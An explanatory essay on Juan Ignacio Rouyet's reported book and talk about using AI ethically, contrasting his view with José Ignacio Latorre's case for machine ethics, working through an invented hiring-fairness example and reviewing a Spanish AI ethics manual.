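# Juan Ignacio Rouyet's "Inteligencia artificial con ética": arguments and reception

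## Juan Ignacio Rouyet and the case for using AI ethically

*Inteligencia artificial con ética* ("Artificial intelligence with ethics") is the reported title of a Spanish-language book by Juan Ignacio Rouyet, a technologist who writes and speaks about what people should want from technology. The book's publication is unconfirmed. Rouyet's public position is easier to establish. It belongs to the ethics of use, which concerns how people should behave when they build, buy or use AI. The related field of machine ethics concerns how to make an AI system's own behaviour follow ethical standards. Rouyet's best-documented argument is that people worry about whether the machine is ethical when they should perhaps be looking at themselves.

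### Career and We The Humans

In *Juan Ignacio Rouyet* (2021), a speaker profile that the technology fair DES posted on 20 April, Rouyet says he has a PhD in computer science and telecommunications engineering and calls himself "first and foremost a digital humanist". His reason for the label is that if people do not think about what they want from technology, machines will do it for them. At the time, he was director of delivery at the consultancy Quint, directed a master's degree in technological entrepreneurship at the Spanish online university UNIR, wrote for the outlet Digital Biz, and was president of the think tank We The Humans.

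A second profile, from 2023, accompanies Rouyet's talk *Estupidez artificial* (2023) on Nebrija University's website. It lists the same organisations and adds the magazine esglobal. Looser descriptions replace his job titles at Quint, where he "helps customers get along with technology", and at UNIR, where he steers students towards sustainable and ethical entrepreneurship. Only his presidency of We The Humans appears as a formal title in both profiles. The two profiles establish his posts in April 2021 and in 2023, but not what he does in 2026.

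Rouyet's role at We The Humans is the one most directly related to AI. According to aivancity's *We The Humans*, an undated description by a partner school near Paris, the think tank is based in Spain, promotes public debate on the use and proper development of AI, and helps organisations to develop and adopt AI ethics. The school names no clients and describes no methods or results. Since this is a partner's courtesy text, it is evidence of the group's aims rather than its achievements.

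Rouyet's jobs have mostly been with the organisations that adopt technology rather than the laboratories that invent it. Someone in that position encounters AI as something a client buys and then has to fit into its work. That may explain what he emphasises, though this is an inference from his career.

### "Artificial stupidity"

The talk's title means "Artificial stupidity". Rouyet gave it at TEDxUNebrija, a locally organised event licensed by TED, and the recording runs for twelve minutes. Nebrija University dates the talk to 2023 and summarises its argument, in translation, as follows: AI seems to be like us, and we worry about whether it is ethical, but perhaps we should ask how we ourselves can be ethical with it.

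The short summary starts from the appearance that AI resembles a person. The worry about its morals follows, because people ask the same questions about something that resembles a person as they do about persons, such as whether it is honest and means well. The summary then plays on two related Spanish verbs, *preocupar* (to worry) and *ocuparse* (to see to something), partly to contrast worrying about a matter with doing something about it. To be an argument and not only advice, this contrast requires a further premise, presumably that the resemblance misleads, as the word "seems" and the talk's title both suggest. The summary does not state that premise outright or include any of the examples Rouyet may have used to defend it.

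Rouyet's wording limits what can be concluded from this. He says "perhaps", so he is proposing a shift of attention rather than declaring machine ethics a mistake. The phrase "ethical with artificial intelligence" is also ambiguous, in Spanish as in English. It could mean behaving well when using AI, or behaving well towards AI, as one might towards an animal. The first reading is much more likely, because the biographical note beside the talk describes technology that makes people kinder, more joyful and more artistic, and doesn't mention the treatment of machines.

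The missing premise has independent defenders. Luciano Floridi, the Italian philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, holds that AI is a form of agency, not intelligence, because it acts and produces effects without understanding anything. He set this out for the Argentine journalist Jorge Fontevecchia, who reports it in *No debemos intentar frenar la IA* (2026). If Floridi is right, asking whether a system has a good or bad character is a category mistake, and responsibility has to rest with whoever built it, bought it or switched it on, which helps Rouyet's case. But Floridi's view also gives a reason to care about the machine's behaviour. A system that acts without understanding will not notice that it is doing harm, so someone should constrain how it acts beforehand.

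An institution can practise the ethics of use without settling any of this. Rouyet's university, UNIR, is an example. Its *Declaration for an Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, dated 30 September 2025, treats responsible use as a challenge for society and for the university. The declaration is an institutional statement, not evidence of Rouyet's personal views, but it illustrates the kind of question that arises when attention shifts from the system to the people around it.

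### Latorre's "yes" to ethics for machines

José Ignacio Latorre, a Spanish quantum physicist, argues forcefully for the contrary emphasis. In a May 2026 article in *Telos*, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, he argued emphatically that there should be ethics for machines. The article was not a reply to Rouyet and never mentions him. Latorre had published a book called *Ética para máquinas* in 2019, four years before the talk. A reviewer in an Argentine computing journal, in a 2020 review also titled *Ética para máquinas*, credited him with a broad view of AI's arrival that avoided catastrophism.

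In 2026, Latorre argued from history that when humans built strong machines, their own strength declined. People stopped climbing stairs and walking long distances, and now they pay to go to the gym. After they built machines that calculate, they lost the ability to divide or to estimate a simple order of magnitude, and they came to believe whatever the computer returned. AI makes decisions, which for Latorre means choosing between options, between good and evil. He therefore reasons that if the two earlier declines are real, a third, ethical decline should follow. He predicts that people will hand their moral principles over to biased interests, coded into programs that the great majority do not understand, and will blame the AI when a decision turns out badly.

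Latorre also claims that a person born today will be less intelligent than the machines around them. He considers it a moral duty to guarantee that such a person can live fully, without artificial coercion or biased manipulation. To him, building ethical principles into AI seems the safest way to preserve democratic life, and possibly the only one.

At its strongest, this argument is a real problem for anyone who places all the responsibility on the user. Good intentions help only with problems the user can see. Someone who cannot follow how a system reached its answer, and who has lost the habit of checking, may be conscientious and still pass on a bad decision. In that case the standards built into the system determine the outcome, and telling the person to use AI ethically may do little to change it.

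Latorre's argument for decline is an analogy with two precedents, which he supports with familiar observations rather than measurements. He also moves quickly from decisions in general to moral ones, though many decisions that machines make, such as which route a van should take, have little moral significance. The larger problem is that the need for ethical machines does not obviously follow from his premises. If people lose moral judgement because they stop exercising it, a machine with excellent ethics gives them more reason to stop. The comparison with the gym suggests instead that people should keep practising by making some decisions themselves. The fear of ethical decline therefore supports Rouyet's emphasis on using AI ethically at least as well as Latorre's on ethical machines.

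Latorre seems aware of this, because the one procedure he works out in detail keeps humans deciding. In his example, a public body must award a contract for a new building through an open tender with reasonable conditions. An AI trained under strict supervision and with minimal bias produces a reasoned judgement, which the human panel sees only after reaching its own decision. If the two agree, the award stands as unanimous. If they differ, the humans must argue why, and the dispute goes to a higher body. If that body finds that the AI erred, the AI's training needs revision; otherwise the AI's judgement prevails. Latorre expects corruption in public contracting to gradually disappear.

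The secrecy is clever because it stops the panel from simply copying the AI. It also makes a corrupt panel explain itself. But nothing triggers a review if the panel and the AI make the same mistake, and an official can still rig a tender when drafting the specification, before any bids arrive. The scheme also depends on the higher body, which needs a standard from outside the AI to judge whether "the AI erred". Latorre does not say who sits on that body or what test it would use.

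### Do the two views conflict?

The ethics of using AI and machine ethics mostly do not conflict. At present, people choose a machine's ethical standards when they decide what to train it on, which outputs to reward and what it must refuse. These choices are human conduct, and the ethics of use covers building AI as well as buying and using it, so a developer who does machine ethics conscientiously is already being "ethical with AI" in Rouyet's sense. A conscientious buyer will also want a system that behaves decently. Spanish researchers seem to pursue both kinds of ethics without difficulty. *Ingeniería de la IA responsable*, published in March 2026 by Funcas, the research foundation of Spain's savings banks, has chapters by Francisco Bellas on AI literacy for responsible use, by Holger Billhardt and colleagues on value-based autonomy for AI agents, and by Carles Sierra on engineering an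 awareness of social values into machines.

Latorre himself faces questions about how people use AI. In *El gran peligro de la IA es un declive ético* (Palomo, 2026), an interview about his newer book, *Un nuevo contrato social*, he described a paper from the quantum technologies centre he directs in Singapore. AI had written all of it, including the abstract and references, and had resolved a conjecture. The paper went online under the name of the person who had guided the AI. Latorre discussed this in terms of what was correct and ethical. The centre still has to decide whose name belongs on the paper, however well the AI system behaves.

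The easy reconciliation breaks down at one point because it depends on people choosing the standards, and Latorre is prepared to share that choice with AI. He calls for a new social contract between nature, humans and AI, under which AI will have duties and rights, and he says people must accept that AI will take part in drafting it. In the tendering example, the AI's judgement can override a human panel. If machines help write the rules that bind them, people only partly choose the standards, and asking humans to behave well no longer covers the whole subject. Rouyet's concern about machines doing people's thinking for them would then apply directly to Latorre's proposal. Even if the two men agreed on every ethical principle, they would still disagree about how much authority to hand over to AI.

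According to Perfil's *Las máquinas solo deberían usarse para fortalecer la autodeterminación humana* (2026), Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen and a leading figure in German machine ethics, thinks moral decisions by machines may be acceptable in some fields but not in others. If engineers were ever to program machines to make life-and-death decisions, she thinks the state should define the algorithms but should not be free to choose principles that involve sacrificing innocent people. She also thinks machines should serve only to strengthen human self-determination. Although she works on machine ethics, much of her answer concerns which humans may set the standard and what limits bind them. That emphasis seems right, and it also applies to decisions with much lower stakes.

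### Why "be fair" does not settle a decision

An ethical principle is a general standard for judging conduct, such as fairness or respect for human autonomy. Both the user and the machine need one, but a principle alone is far from enough for either to act on. The following example is invented and does not come from any of the writers above.

A company uses an AI tool to shortlist job applicants. The tool shortlists 30 of the 100 applicants from group A and 20 of the 100 from group B. Has the company followed its policy of being fair?

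Group B does worse when measured by selection rate, at 20% against 30%. But the company might think that fairness concerns qualified applicants, in which case the answer depends on how many there were. For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone on the shortlist is qualified.

| Situation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted, if each group has 40 | 75% | 50% |
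| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted, if A has 60 and B has 40 | 50% | 50% |
| The same 60 and 40, after the company evens the shortlist to 25 each | 42% | 63% |

If each group has 40 qualified people, the tool looks unfair on both measures. If one group has 60 and the other has 40, qualified applicants in both groups have a one-in-two chance, so the tool looks fair on the second measure but still fails the first. If the company then evens up the shortlist, the tool meets the first measure but fails the second. Sincerity about fairness can't resolve this conflict. Someone has to decide which measure counts and who judges whether an applicant is "qualified". If that label comes from past managers' ratings, it may carry their prejudices.

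Group B's selection rate is ten percentage points lower than group A's, or two-thirds of it. A company that tolerates gaps of up to ten points would pass the tool, while one that requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher would fail it. The gap could also arise by chance. If every applicant had the same 25% chance of selection, a gap of ten or more people in either direction would occur in roughly one batch out of eight. One such batch is a reason to look harder. The same percentages among 1,000 applicants per group would almost never arise by chance.

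If the company settles on a measure and a limit, it must also decide who may switch the tool off when it exceeds that limit. The recruiter who sees the shortlist may lack the authority, the manager who has it may never see the figures by group, and the supplier that can alter the tool may have no obligation to do so. These are matters of AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or a state decides how AI is built and used. The company could write its chosen measure into the tool, as Latorre would presumably want, and the tool might then apply it more consistently than any recruiter. The company would still need a named person who receives the figures and can halt the shortlisting while applicants can still be reconsidered.

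## The book's principles, advice to organisations, readers and reception

Twelve web and news searches found no publisher's page, table of contents, extract, review, author interview or reader rating for *Inteligencia artificial con ética*. The searches did not cover Amazon's customer reviews. The book's publisher, date, edition, principles, cases, intended readers and reception therefore remain unknown.

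Two biographical notes on Rouyet, one posted by DES in 2021 and the other beside his TEDx talk, mention outlets he writes for but no book. Speakers with a book to sell usually mention it, so *Inteligencia artificial con ética*, if it exists, may well have come out after the talk, though this is weak evidence. The talk's title, *Estupidez artificial*, could cause confusion. It is unclear whether Rouyet also published a book under that title, and any review or rating of such a book would not apply to *Inteligencia artificial con ética*.

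### A confirmed manual for similar readers

One confirmed book that offers Spanish readers practical guidance on AI ethics is *Manual de ética aplicada en inteligencia artificial*, by Villas Olmeda and Camacho Ibáñez. It is written for students and professionals, technical or not, in fields from data science to digital marketing. The promotional cover copy is also aimed at people who make business decisions with AI. Both writers have backgrounds in the technology industry, and Villas Olmeda, like Rouyet, has worked for UNIR. Even so, their manual is not a guide to what Rouyet may have written.

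The manual assumes little knowledge of philosophy. It explains what ethics is and whether technology is neutral before introducing any principles. The later chapters seem more demanding, so a marketing manager and a data scientist will probably use different parts of the book. The privacy chapter, for example, covers homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

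The book's four main principles are responsibility, privacy, fairness and explainability (roughly, whether people can find out why a system produced a given result). To define a principle, Villas Olmeda and Camacho Ibáñez use a glossary from the IEEE, the international engineers' association. One of its definitions describes a proposition so fundamental and obvious that it needs no defence. For examples, they use a collection by the independent group AI Ethics Lab, which had gathered more than 100 principles from documents published up to May 2021. Choosing four from so many does require some justification, even if each principle seems obvious.

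The authors define ethical principles for AI more narrowly, as principles that help to preserve people's rights and freedoms without holding back technological innovation. They expect the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to shape any list of these principles, and add that the application matters, since recommending music differs from recognising military targets.

The second half of that definition is hard to accept. If a company finds that its system harms some users and that the repair will take six months, respect for their rights may require the delay, and a principle that demanded it would hold back innovation. The manual offers a partial answer in its comparison with car brakes, which let people drive faster because they trust that they can stop. This is plausible as a claim about the long run. But drivers trust brakes only because they slow the car when pressed, so a company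 that wants the same benefit has to accept some slowing too.

### From a principle to a decision

The manual proposes a four-step process: see, think, choose and act. Seeing means developing the moral sensitivity to notice an ethical problem, and thinking means ethical reasoning. The manual links choosing to the stages of moral development and acting to the formation of character. All four steps mainly concern the person who decides, whom Rouyet also emphasises in his talk.

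A hypothetical case shows the limits of the steps. A company wants to know whether its shortlisting tool treats ethnic groups equally, but it has never asked applicants for their ethnicity, in order to protect their privacy. It therefore can't calculate selection rates by group.

At the first step, a recruiter has to realise that leaving ethnicity off the form does not make the tool neutral, because an address or a school can stand in for it. The second step reveals a conflict between fairness, which is a reason for the company to collect the data, and privacy, which is a reason not to. The third requires choosing between them. The fourth may take courage if the recruiter's manager would rather not know.

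The four steps could change the decision in a company that had never thought about the matter, mainly because of the first step. They are less useful to a company that already sees the conflict, because they don't rank fairness against privacy, and two conscientious recruiters could follow them carefully and disagree.

The manual's technical material is more useful here. Its privacy chapter discusses the dilemma between privacy and transparency and covers differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. In the invented case, applicants could volunteer their ethnicity to an outside auditor, who would give the company only noisy totals for each group. European data-protection law restricts the use of such data, so the company would need legal advice before asking. With thousands of applicants, the totals would still show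 a large gap between groups, but if a group had only twenty people, noise strong enough to protect each of them could hide it. Someone would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for how much accuracy, but that question is much easier to answer than whether fairness matters more than privacy.

### Responsibility inside an organisation

The chapter on responsibility covers who is responsible, for what, to whom and on what basis. Part of its answer draws on the idea of a profession, in which society grants a group of experts status and income because their work does a particular good, and the experts owe society that good in return. Professional associations supervise their members, and states add regulation where the risks are high, as in finance. Villas Olmeda and Camacho Ibáñez include software developers among these professionals.

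They illustrate the point with a photograph of a carelessly painted road. They ask readers to imagine that the road markings are a report, a subroutine or a reply to a tender, and then to think of one colleague who might work like that and another who never would. The exercise makes responsibility personal, and it probably works well in a classroom. But reputation is a safeguard only if other people see the bad work. Any driver can see a crooked line, but a careless subroutine may stay in a product for years, and the people it harms may never learn that it exists or who wrote it. Many people who buy and configure AI also belong to no professional body that could discipline them.

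That leaves the employer to do much of the checking, but the manual has far less on who should be able to stop a system, and on what evidence, than on how to measure its bias. The chapters on fairness and explainability take up about 90 pages between them, with tours of software such as Aequitas and IBM's fairness toolkit. Governance for responsible AI (page 124) and organisational factors in ethical decisions get about a page each. Short sections can still contain good rules, and the manual also spends roughly five pages on a framework for putting principles into operation and about four on analysing risk, including impact and accountability.
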